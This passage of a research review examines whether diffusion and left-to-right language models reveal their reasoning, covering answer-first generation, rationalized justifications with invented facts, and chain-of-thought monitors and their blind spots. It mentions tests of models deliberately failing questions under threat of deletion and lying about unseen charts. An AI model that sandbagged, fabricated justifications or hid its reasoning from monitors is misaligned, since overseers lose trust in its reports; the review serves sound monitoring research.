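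The 85% is impressive only if a candidate is unlikely to match by chance. The categories cover up to 21 positions, including the candidate's own, and each position contributes its final token and 50 neighbours. That makes at most 21 × 51 = 1,071 different tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary would almost always fall into the last category.

But a model's guesses differ from random draws from the vocabulary. Early predictions are likely to include many common words and punctuation marks, which appear in almost any passage. The table shows how often a token would appear at least once in 21 positions if it were scattered at random through the text.

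| Share of the text that the token makes up | Chance of appearing within 21 positions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

These chances are for exact matches only, and the 50 neighbours raise them. A comma or "the" would often find a match in a text on any subject, but a match for "photosynthesis" would be evidence of a forecast. Engels and colleagues do not give a chance baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 85% consists of common words. One baseline would be how often the candidates match the final text from a different prompt. A stricter one would use the final text from another run of the same prompt.

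The similarity categories may also include candidates that the finished text doesn't reveal. In the number sequence where DiffusionGemma had to write "Gold", it first wrote a 3 that later disappeared. The surrounding text is mostly digits, so the 3 would probably count as matching or resembling a nearby token. In the question about square numbers, the model's early answer of 9 would probably count as similar to its final answer of 8. Both digits are easy to read, but an observer who saw only the finished text would miss them. The 85% figure therefore supports the claim that the candidates are readable much more strongly than the claim that the finished text makes them redundant.

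Conversely, a candidate in the last category isn't necessarily cryptic. If "weather" is a candidate reason for a cancelled ferry but the model finally writes that the harbour froze, "weather" may match nothing in the final text, although any reader would understand it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not airtight, and warn that calling such vectors interpretable could lead someone to dismiss deceptive reasoning as harmless.

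### One candidate per position

In August 2026, other researchers repeated the truncation experiment to find out why stricter limits lowered the scores. The restricted model often got stuck in a loop, repeating one token without reaching an answer. DiffusionGemma's developers had seen similar loops in an earlier version of the model without any truncation, which suggests that the loops come from a problem with the sampling procedure rather than a lack of information.

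The researchers therefore made the sampler more cautious.

| Setting | Normal | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, from first to last step | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Limit on the total entropy of kept tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Lower temperatures sharpen the predictions more. With gentler sharpening, the model largely avoided the loops and needed only one token per position to perform well.

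A vector restricted in this way contains little beyond the top prediction and its probability. DiffusionGemma can evidently manage on these benchmarks without passing lower-ranked candidates from step to step. However, the gentler sampler also allows twice as many steps, and the canvas carries information forward at each one, so the extra steps may partly make up for what the vectors lose. Under normal settings, the model may still use the lower-ranked candidates to finish sooner.

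### Low-ranked candidates that change the text

The same researchers then looked for tasks in which the lower-ranked candidates do matter. In one, they asked DiffusionGemma to write any capital letter from A to W, followed by the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model usually answered "G, J".

Partway through a run, researchers added some probability to a different letter at the first position while keeping G in the lead. When they added H, the top prediction for the second letter changed one step later from J, three places after G, to K, three places after H. Across many such changes, the letter that responded most strongly was usually the one that matched the added letter. An observer who tracked only the top predictions would have seen G followed by K and had no explanation for it.

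They also added several letters at once. All the matching letters responded together more often than chance would explain, so the network can apply the same shift to several alternatives in a single pass. The researchers suggest that it represents the alphabet as points on a circle, in which case moving three places along is a rotation. If $M$ is that rotation, then

$$M(0.6\,e_G + 0.4\,e_H) = 0.6\,M e_G + 0.4\,M e_H,$$

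which is a blend of 60% J and 40% K. The network needs no extra machinery to handle a blend, because a rotation treats each part of it separately.

They found no significant effect for tasks that involved multiplication or absolute values. Multiplying a letter's place in the alphabet by three would move each letter by a different amount, so a single rotation couldn't do it. This evidence suggests that DiffusionGemma can calculate with several alternatives at once only in special cases.

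The letter task also helps show whether the network uses the candidates with their ordinary meanings, which truncation does not settle. A network could use ordinary words as a private code, and a list of its top candidates would then look harmless but mislead the reader. In the letter task, however, adding H had the effect that H should have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a broader test, in which researchers replace the content of a state with a paraphrase and check whether performance drops. For DiffusionGemma, that could mean swapping candidates for close synonyms before the next step.

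In the letter task, the researchers inserted the extra candidate themselves. To find a case that arises without interference, they asked the model for a palindrome made of whole words. The canvas first read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which is not a palindrome because its reversal begins "all fall leaves". After a few steps, the text changed to "All for one and one for all", which is a palindrome. The words of the second phrase had almost no probability at first but became more likely while the first phrase was still on the canvas.

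The researchers could prevent the change by removing the second phrase's words from the predictions after a certain step. The phrase's growing probability was therefore an early sign of the change and also partly caused it. Removing equally probable but unrelated words would be a useful comparison, because any disturbance at this stage might have kept the first phrase in place.

The palindrome is also a convincing case in which the model considers two texts with different meanings, which Engels and colleagues had looked for without success. An observer could recognise the second phrase among the candidates because it is a famous motto. Two unfamiliar sentences of the same length would be harder to separate.

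These two tasks are consistent with the benchmark results, because the researchers searched for tasks of this kind, and a few prompts in which a low-ranked candidate matters would hardly affect a benchmark average. But the tasks show that equal scores don't prove the texts are the same. The motto started near zero, so a 3% threshold could have removed it just as it began to grow.

### Why the result may not carry over

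The experiments on DiffusionGemma are good evidence that the vectors passed between denoising steps work mainly as lists of likely words. Removing everything below the top few candidates does little harm to the model's benchmark scores, and most of those top candidates resemble the text it goes on to write. In the cases where a low-ranked candidate changed the output, people could read that candidate. Nobody has shown this for every prompt, and it doesn't apply to the activations inside a pass, which remain as hard to read as those in other models.

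Much of the result follows from how DiffusionGemma is built. Every vector starts as an average of word embeddings, and training pushes the probabilities behind that average towards real text. Engels and colleagues stress that their findings depend heavily on these choices. A model like Jo and colleagues', which passes on hidden activations, would give an observer no list of words to shorten.

DiffusionGemma also began as a left-to-right model and seems to have kept many of that model's internal representations. In the August experiments, probes trained on Gemma 4's activations to detect 56 concepts largely still worked on DiffusionGemma. Directions for steering the text also carried over, although the two models' activations became less similar in later layers. A diffusion model that learned to pass vectors between steps from the start would not begin with a left-to-right model's representations,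 so its own might be less familiar.

More training that rewards correct answers could also weaken the link between intermediate states and ordinary words. Imitating text teaches a network to use words in their usual sense, whereas this training reinforces any intermediate state that leads to a correct answer. DiffusionGemma's vectors were still readable after its second training stage, which rewarded good answers, but Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of such training might change this.

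Canvas size matters for a similar reason. DiffusionGemma has to finish its text every 256 tokens, so it writes out a long chain of reasoning in many finished blocks. With a canvas of several thousand tokens, a model could complete the whole argument in a single denoising run, and everything it considered and dropped would exist only in the intermediate states.

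## Whether the reasoning on the page produced the answer

A diffusion model can write its answer first and fill in the reasoning around it afterwards. If a finished text has three lines of arithmetic followed by "so the answer is 42", the model may have written the 42 before any of the arithmetic, and the text would look the same either way. A monitor that relies on such reasoning could miss how the model got its answer. Left-to-right models can also settle on an answer before they reason in words, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer, but they can't write the last line first. When a diffusion model does this, a record of its steps shows it.

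### How often the answer comes first

Yeom and colleagues call a response answer-first if the answer is in place before half of the reasoning tokens above it are. On MATH-500 problems with a canvas of 512 tokens, 74% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first. The answer was typically in place after 23% of the run.

LLaDA never revises an answer once it is in place, so nothing written afterwards can have influenced it. The table shows the median share of the reasoning that each model wrote after the answer.

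| Canvas | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 80% | 84% | 2% |
| 512 tokens | 77% | 80% | 2% |
| 1,024 tokens | 2% | 6% | 1% |

The same model can therefore write most of its reasoning before or after the answer, depending on how much space it gets. Runs varied widely around the median, though. Even with 1,024 tokens, LLaDA wrote at least a tenth of its reasoning after the answer in about 43% of runs.

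Asking for reasoning doesn't ensure that it comes before the answer. On 1,069 GSM8K problems, 15.9% of responses were answer-first when the prompt only specified how the response should end, and the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised that share to 24.5%.

A diffusion language model can do better than guessing before it has written out its reasoning. In Yeom and colleagues' four-option task, LLaDA typically filled the reserved answer position after about 2% of the run and was right 86.7% of the time. Keeping the position blank until halfway through the run corrected 4.5% of the answers and made 1.2% wrong. For about 94% of the questions, having half of the reasoning in place first didn't change whether the answer was right. Dream was right only 55.3% of the time and gained more from the delay, which corrected 18.0% of its answers and made 3.6% wrong. Yeom and colleagues note that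 even an early answer can draw on several full passes of the network, so some of the reasoning may take place in the hidden activations.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, studied LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. On three benchmarks, the top prediction for the answer reached its final value, on average, between about step 2 and step 7 of 64. At that point, 89% to 98% of the space before the answer was still unwritten. On the two benchmarks where they compared right and wrong answers, the average unwritten share was above 95% for both kinds of answer. However, they had prevented LaViDa from ending its text early, so some of the late text may be filler rather than reasoning.

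They then shortened the blocks from 128 tokens to 8 on V*Bench, a test of finding small details in pictures. The answer now settled when only 1.7% of the space before it was unwritten, but accuracy changed little, from 41.9% to 39.8%. Some of that drop came from responses in which the scoring program found no answer. Among the rest, accuracy rose slightly, from 41.9% to 43.4%. Writing the reasoning first evidently did little for LaViDa on this task. DiffusionGemma's results on the same benchmark are similar: of the answers the program could read, 64.0% were right with a prompt for reasoning and 64.4% with a prompt for only the option letter. Spotting a small object may need little reasoning in words.

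### A wrong answer that corrects itself

DiffusionGemma can revise its tokens, so an answer that appears before the reasoning may still depend on that reasoning. Engels and colleagues show this by asking the model how many squares lie between 400 and 800 and telling it to give the answer first.

At step 5 (labeled step 4 because the count starts from zero), the model's top prediction for the answer was 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps, the model filled in its reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

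The correction is right. The square root of 400 is 20 and that of 800 is about 28.3, so the eight whole numbers from 21 to 28 have squares in between: 441, 484, 529, 576, 625, 676, 729 and 784. Including 400 would give nine, so the first answer may have been a small counting error rather than a guess.

The record of the steps shows that the answer changed from 9 to 8 after the reasoning appeared. This suggests that the reasoning mattered, although someone who read only the finished text, where "8" comes before the explanation, might suspect otherwise. The order of events doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the change, because three more passes of the network might have corrected the 9 without any written squares. Researchers could test this by keeping the reasoning positions filled with noise and checking whether the 9 stays.

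### Wrong answers that lock in

DiffusionGemma doesn't always correct itself. Engels and colleagues also saw it settle on a wrong answer and the words around it before it had completed the reasoning, after which the answer was hard to change. They call this locking in.

It was common when the right answer would take up a different number of positions. Suppose the canvas reads "There are 12 square numbers" and the reasoning then shows that the answer is 8. Every word after the answer has to move one position to the left. Changing only the 1 to an 8 gives 82, and changing only the 2 to "square" makes that word appear twice. A joint move is probably difficult because the network predicts each position separately, and each token fits its neighbours best as it is. Changing 9 to 8, by contrast, requires only one new token.

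Engels and colleagues also saw wrong answers lock in when no words had to move. They suggest that the model can correct a wrong answer only if its prediction of the answer stays uncertain until the reasoning has settled. If so, training a model to reach confident predictions in fewer steps, as Google DeepMind did with DiffusionGemma, could make lock-in more common.

If a model locks in a wrong answer but its reasoning is sound, the two can visibly disagree, for example when the text lists eight squares but gives the answer as nine. The error is harder for a monitor to detect if the model adapts the reasoning to the wrong answer.

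### Reasoning that adapts to a wrong answer

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) tested how often LLaDA settles on an answer before writing its reasoning. The model received a factual claim with evidence and had to write a verdict, true or false, and a short justification. It usually settled on the verdict within the first few denoising steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

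Devasier then put the wrong verdict on the canvas and let LLaDA fill in the justification. According to a judge model, 44% of the justifications contradicted the verdict and supported the correct one. Another 37% defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, 13% did so with invented facts, and 6% failed in other ways. One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett became a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020, and the evidence confirmed her appointment but gave no date. With the verdict fixed as false, LLaDA wrote that the real date was 26 September. A reader who saw only the finished text would think the wrong date was the reason for the verdict.

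In the reverse test, LLaDA received these faulty justifications, with telltale words such as "true" and "false" masked, and had to fill in the verdict. It gave the right verdict in 57.3% of cases, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by people. Its verdicts can therefore depend heavily on a justification already on the canvas. In an ordinary run, though, the verdict comes first, so most of the justification can't have influenced it.

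Making LLaDA write more of the justification first did not help.

| Share of the justification written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

Devasier found that the model often had the right verdict early on but reversed it as errors built up in the justification. Accuracy fell so far that, with the longest delay, LLaDA did no better than if it had answered "false" every time. That answer would have been right for about 71% of the claims in the reverse test, a share inferred from the accuracy figures for true and false claims.

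Yeom and colleagues found the opposite when they delayed answers to maths questions. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. The fact-checking prompts already included the evidence, so the model needed little reasoning to reach a verdict, and writing a justification mainly gave it chances to make mistakes. Word problems require calculations that are easier to do on the page. The fact-checking canvas also had only 64 tokens, and Devasier tested only LLaDA.

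### Scrambling the reasoning

The researchers who tested DiffusionGemma with letters and palindromes in August 2026 also measured how much its answers depend on the written reasoning. They replaced some of the reasoning with random tokens, held these in place at every step, and checked whether the answer changed. For comparison, they also held the model's original reasoning in place. They repeated the test with different shares of the reasoning replaced and averaged how often the answer changed. For example, if the answer changed in 10% of runs with a quarter replaced, 30% with half and 80% with three quarters, the average would be 40%.

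The problems came from four families:

- trick questions with a tempting wrong answer
- counting or listing tasks
- harder arithmetic and listing tasks
- chains in which the model has to compute a result and then transform it

In a well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, although ten cents comes to mind.

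Three language models rated each problem's difficulty from only the problem and its correct answer. The researchers also recorded the step after which the answer on the canvas stopped changing, taking the median of five runs. Difficulty, dependence on the reasoning and the step at which the answer settled were all correlated. Scrambling the reasoning rarely changed the answer on easy problems but did so more often on hard ones, where the answer also settled later.

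Prediction entropy shows the same difference within a run. Where scrambling had little effect, the model became certain of the answer before it became certain of the reasoning, but where scrambling had a large effect, the answer stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled. The researchers plotted only one run per problem, but the pattern is useful because an observer can record when an answer settles without scrambling anything.

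This is better evidence than the squares example because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. It suggests that DiffusionGemma's answers depend on its written reasoning for hard problems but largely don't for easy ones. However, the correlations compare different problems, and difficulty may cause both the late answers and the dependence on reasoning. If so, a late answer in one run wouldn't show that this run relied more on its reasoning than another run of the same problem. Comparing several runs of each problem would test this.

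An answer that stays the same after the reasoning is scrambled may still have come from that reasoning in the original run. Someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper can usually do the sum again in their head after losing the paper. Similarly, DiffusionGemma may use its written steps when they are there and work out the answer from the prompt when they aren't.

A changed answer isn't conclusive either, because replacing the reasoning with random tokens both removes it and adds clutter. DiffusionGemma should cope with the clutter better than most models, since random tokens ordinarily fill its undecided positions. But it can ordinarily overwrite them, and here it couldn't. A more precise test would replace one number in the reasoning with a plausible wrong one and check whether the answer changes to match. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought in this way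 to test whether a wrong step affects what the model writes next.

### A digit that disappears

The finished text can also lack a token that the model wrote along the way. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number follows from earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Wherever a number ended in 3, the model had to write "Gold" instead of the 3. The table shows how this can work, using invented numbers.

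| Stage | Canvas |
|---|---|
| The model writes the 3 | 5, 8, 13, … |
| It fills in the later numbers | 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 |
| It replaces the 3 | 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34, 55 |

Calculating 21 requires the value 13, but the instruction prohibits writing it. DiffusionGemma only sometimes solved the task, and when it did, it often wrote the 3 first and replaced it once the later numbers had settled. In other runs, "Gold" rose to second or third place among the predictions but never replaced the digit. Engels and colleagues suspect this is another form of lock-in.

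They describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later numbers, but they only observed it in the record of the steps and report no intervention. Their interpretation fits the order of events and the difficulty of the task, which they say Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, can't do without writing out its reasoning. But the diffusion model only "often" took this route, so it may sometimes have succeeded without the 3. It could also have worked from "Gold", since the prompt says which digit the word stands for. Blocking the 3 at that position in every step would show whether the later numbers depend on it, especially if blocking some other digit made no difference.

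Anyone who knows the instruction can reverse the same substitution in the finished text, turning "1Gold" back into 13, and check the sums. The text therefore still shows the value the model used, though not the steps it took. If the model had to replace both 3 and 7 with "Gold", the word alone would not show which digit it replaced.

### What a monitor can tell from the finished text

Engels and colleagues also tested whether DiffusionGemma's finished text is as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's. They used tests from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and answer and has to infer something about how the model behaved.

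| Kind of test | What the monitor has to detect | Datasets compared |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether an addition to the prompt, such as a hint, influenced the model | 4 of 9 |
| Process | Whether the reasoning uses a theorem that the solution requires | 2 of 2 |
| Outcome | Whether the model pretends to have read a chart that the prompt did not include | 0 of 1 |

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the others.

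The two models had similar scores, but the comparison covers only six of the 12 datasets. Engels and colleagues left out five intervention datasets because the added text did not change at least one model's behaviour enough. They left out the chart test because DiffusionGemma never lied about the missing chart. These are sensible reasons, since a monitor can't detect an influence or a lie that doesn't occur. But the omitted datasets include some of the closest to safety concerns, such as one that tests whether a model deliberately fails questions about dangerous weapons when the prompt threatens it with deletion. Most of the remaining tests are about hints and theorems in maths and science questions.

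DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's should have been harder to monitor. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for the difference in length, because developers can't set how long either model's reasoning is.

The length of the responses matters more, because they filled many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order. If the answer is on the tenth canvas, the reasoning on the first nine was complete before the answer's position existed. The model could fill in reasoning around a written answer only on the last canvas. The tests therefore provide little evidence about short responses, where the whole argument forms at once. Engels and colleagues suggest new tests with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning to fill this gap.

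A model that settled on an answer and then wrote a textbook derivation would also pass the process tests, because the derivation would mention the right theorem. Intervention tests are more informative because the text they add is known to have changed the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention that text is incomplete.

A monitor might do better if it saw the drafts as well as the finished text. Engels and colleagues propose giving it the top candidates from the intermediate steps, possibly after removing duplicates and tokens similar to the final ones. Dropping the similar tokens would save space but could remove evidence the monitor needs, such as the early 9 in the squares question or the 3 that later disappeared.

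No test of this proposal appears to have been published by early October 2026. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), released a month before the proposal, instead uses a linear probe as a safety monitor for diffusion models. A probe takes little enough compute to run all the time, but it produces a score rather than text the monitor can read.

A monitor with every draft would still have to work out which tokens led to which. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues distinguish understanding each snapshot of a computation from reconstructing how the model got from one to the next. They consider this reconstruction harder for DiffusionGemma than for left-to-right models, because a word can depend on words anywhere on the canvas, including ones the model has since replaced.

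## How far left-to-right models reveal their output in advance

On the star graphs, the left-to-right models were the ones that learned to look ahead. In ordinary left-to-right models, researchers can decode rhymes, answers and the likely success of a program from the activations before the model writes any of that text. The evidence therefore doesn't support the view that diffusion models plan their text while left-to-right models improvise. The two kinds of model differ more in how much an observer can read without decoding anything.

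At each step, an observer can see a left-to-right model's text so far and the probability it gives to every possible next token. These probabilities sometimes hint at later words. If a model has written "Someone who handles financial records is" and gives "an" a high probability, the next noun is more likely to be "accountant" than "bookkeeper". Such hints rarely reach more than a word or two ahead, whereas LLaDA outputs candidates for every masked position at every step. To learn more about what a left-to-right model will write, an observer has to let it continue, interrupt it and ask for its answer, or decode its activations.

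### Preparing for later tokens

Earlier studies had shown that probes on a left-to-right model's activations can predict tokens beyond the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, considered two explanations. The network might compute something at one position only because it will be useful at later positions, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help predict the next token might also happen to help predict later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. For example, a network about to write "Warsaw" as Marie Curie's birthplace needs information about Poland. If the text later mentions her first language, the same information is useful again, although the network did not compute it for that purpose.

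Ordinary training can produce both. Let $\ell_j$ be the error in the prediction at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the network's weights as used at position $i$. Training adjusts the computation at position $i$ according to

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The first term rewards a good prediction of the next token, and the sum rewards anything that helps with later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the sum. These models can still use breadcrumbs, but their training doesn't reward pre-caching, so the difference in performance between them and ordinary models shows how much pre-caching matters.

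They first made up a task in which some outputs depend on a calculation over the ten previous inputs. The calculation is much easier if the network does part of it in advance, at each input. Ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic models between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero. A left-to-right model can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it.

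Predicting ordinary text required much less of this. The table shows results for a 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2's design. The perplexities are calculated from the reported errors.

| Training | Prediction error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text, so breadcrumbs account for most of what this network passes forward. The gap between myopic and ordinary models grew with size in a series of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, and the 64-token training texts left little room for long-range preparation.

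Training rewards a left-to-right model for using whatever helps it predict a token when it reaches that position, but not directly for predicting the token ten positions in advance. Masked diffusion training doesn't make this distinction, because predicting distant tokens is part of the task.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a good test because the first line constrains the last word of the second. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes them. They built a more readable substitute, with 30 million features, for parts of the network and used it to trace which features contributed to each word.

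The model continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new word doesn't rhyme, but the rest of the line leads up to it naturally, so the injection changed more than the last word.

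The 70% measures how often Claude wrote towards a word that researchers had supplied, not how often it plans. The figure may include near-synonyms, because one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues print for "rabbit" ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether their tool missed the plans in the other poems or the model had none.

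Studies of open models in 2026 disagree about how common such planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average activations for two families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ing" and "-ight", and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In all but the weakest models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the correct rhyme without this change. They conclude that planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

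But Maar and colleagues chose whichever position had the largest effect, either the line break or the last word before it. Changing the last word gives weaker evidence of a plan, because even a model that didn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line would then attend back to the altered sound.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested the two positions separately. In the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. To test whether this information affected the rhyme, Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, but the same replacement at the last word worked well.

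*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting an internal representation as planning only if it causes both the later word and the words that prepare for it. Qwen-3 14B meets this standard over short distances. In the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" are active before the article, and suppressing such features made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. The smallest models in the family always chose "a".

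In couplets, the same family mostly failed the second half of the test. The models usually began the second line with little planning, and features that mark the approaching end of a line then directed attention back to the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original line's words did.

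Maar and colleagues report evidence of preparation in every model. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word. The model chose the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. A shared topic might explain some of this, since a line about the night may end in "light" whether or not the model planned it. The evidence so far suggests that larger models sometimes plan a rhyme, but that not every model that rhymes plans ahead.

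Ma and Rui also tested how far ahead their probes could predict ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyming word was also about eight tokens past the line break. Left-to-right models therefore don't store a general preview of their text. None of these four rhyme studies includes a diffusion model, so they don't show whether LLaDA's predictions for ordinary text would be better at that distance.

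### Success and answers before the first word

A model's activations can also contain information about a whole response before the model starts writing it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A linear probe on the last token of each prompt predicted whether the model's program would pass its tests.

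| Information used for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.881 |
| Activations, with the linear effect of prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Prompt length therefore explains little of the probe's success, but problem difficulty could explain much more. The problems range from easy to hard, and the model solved 40.1% of them at the first attempt, so a probe that detected only difficulty would do well without any information about the coming program. Success evidently depended much more on the problem than on the attempt, since the model solved only 20 of the 266 problems it had failed at first within four more attempts, even though it received the error message each time.

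Chiu and Liu likewise attributed most of the signal at step 1 in diffusion models to difficulty. Di Cicco's score was higher, but the two studies used different problems and models, so the comparison doesn't show that left-to-right models reveal more in advance.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five left-to-right models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on questions that had two possible answers. Researchers trained a probe to predict the model's final answer, which is more specific than success or failure, from the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning began. The table shows the range of scores across the models and three results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B.

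| Task | Probe's AUROC, all models | Gemma's accuracy without reasoning | Gemma's accuracy with reasoning | Gemma's answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 2% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.808 to 0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 52% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 20% |

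The answer is easiest to decode in advance on questions where reasoning helps least. Someone who knows when the iPhone came out can tell without writing out any steps that no one had one at Iwo Jima, and the same seems to be true of the models.

On the sports questions, the probe scored 0.956 for Gemma, yet replacing the reasoning with dots changed half of the 50 answers tested. The activations evidently contained information about the final answer, but Gemma often needed the written reasoning to reach it.

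The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations while the models wrote, to test whether it affects the answer. This flipped answers more often than adding an unrelated direction of equal size. In one case, a model that had correctly described Lionel Messi as a footballer now called him a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. LLaDA also sometimes invented facts when Devasier held a wrong verdict in place on its canvas.

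The push continued while the model wrote the answer, so it may have partly changed the choice of that word rather than an earlier decision. Many of the altered responses were also poor. In 108 of 200 randomly sampled ones, a judge model found both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

The result is also weaker for reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. In OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering the model along the probe's direction had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning.

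### Interrupting the reasoning

A left-to-right model can also reveal its current answer if someone cuts its reasoning short and asks for one. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced this as a test of whether the reasoning affects the answer. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write reasoning, usually three to six sentences long, for multiple-choice questions. They then cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn and checked whether the model gave the same answer as with the full reasoning. The table shows four of their eight tasks, and its last column is an average over the cutting points.

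| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On three of the eight tasks, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers without improving accuracy, presumably because it replaced right answers with wrong ones nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks, which fits the idea that a model doesn't use its reasoning when it can do the task without it.

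Later work applies the method to reasoning models, which write much longer texts. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a version that inserts the end-of-thinking marker after each step and then prompts for an answer. This produces a series of provisional answers, much like those Wang and colleagues extracted from LLaDA's denoising steps. LLaDA produces its provisional answers during its ordinary passes, but a left-to-right model needs a separate short run for each one.

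*Concise-9B* (2026) measured when an answer settles by requesting one every 2,048 tokens. It counted an answer as fixed from the first request after which it never changed. In half of the runs, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of the thinking. On average, about two thirds of the thinking in correct runs and 59% in wrong runs came after that point.

This is a stricter measure than Li and colleagues' hit rates for LLaDA, which count from the first match. Even so, the left-to-right model's answer settled early. Its wrong answers also settled early, whereas LLaDA's wrong answers usually changed late in the run. However, the problems and models were different, and the same share of a run can represent very different amounts of work. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the first 36% is 3,600 tokens. The measure would also miss a change that reversed between two requests.

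*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that reasoning models given only the first quarter of their reasoning still solved nearly half of the problems they had solved with all of it. The diffusion model Dream was similar, reaching about two fifths of its full GSM8K score after about a quarter of a run. The models and problems differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the comparison gives no sign that diffusion makes answers available much earlier than left-to-right generation does.

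Answers don't always settle this early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 5% of the runs that ended correctly already gave the correct answer after the first reasoning step. Given only the question, the model was right 1.5% of the time, so it could rarely answer without working through the problem. An early answer can also be a poor predictor of the final one. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how reasoning models interpret words such as "some", which in everyday use often implies "not all". When interrupted after 128 tokens, EXAONE-Deep accepted this everyday reading in 61.5% of cases, but in only 17.9% by the end of its reasoning.

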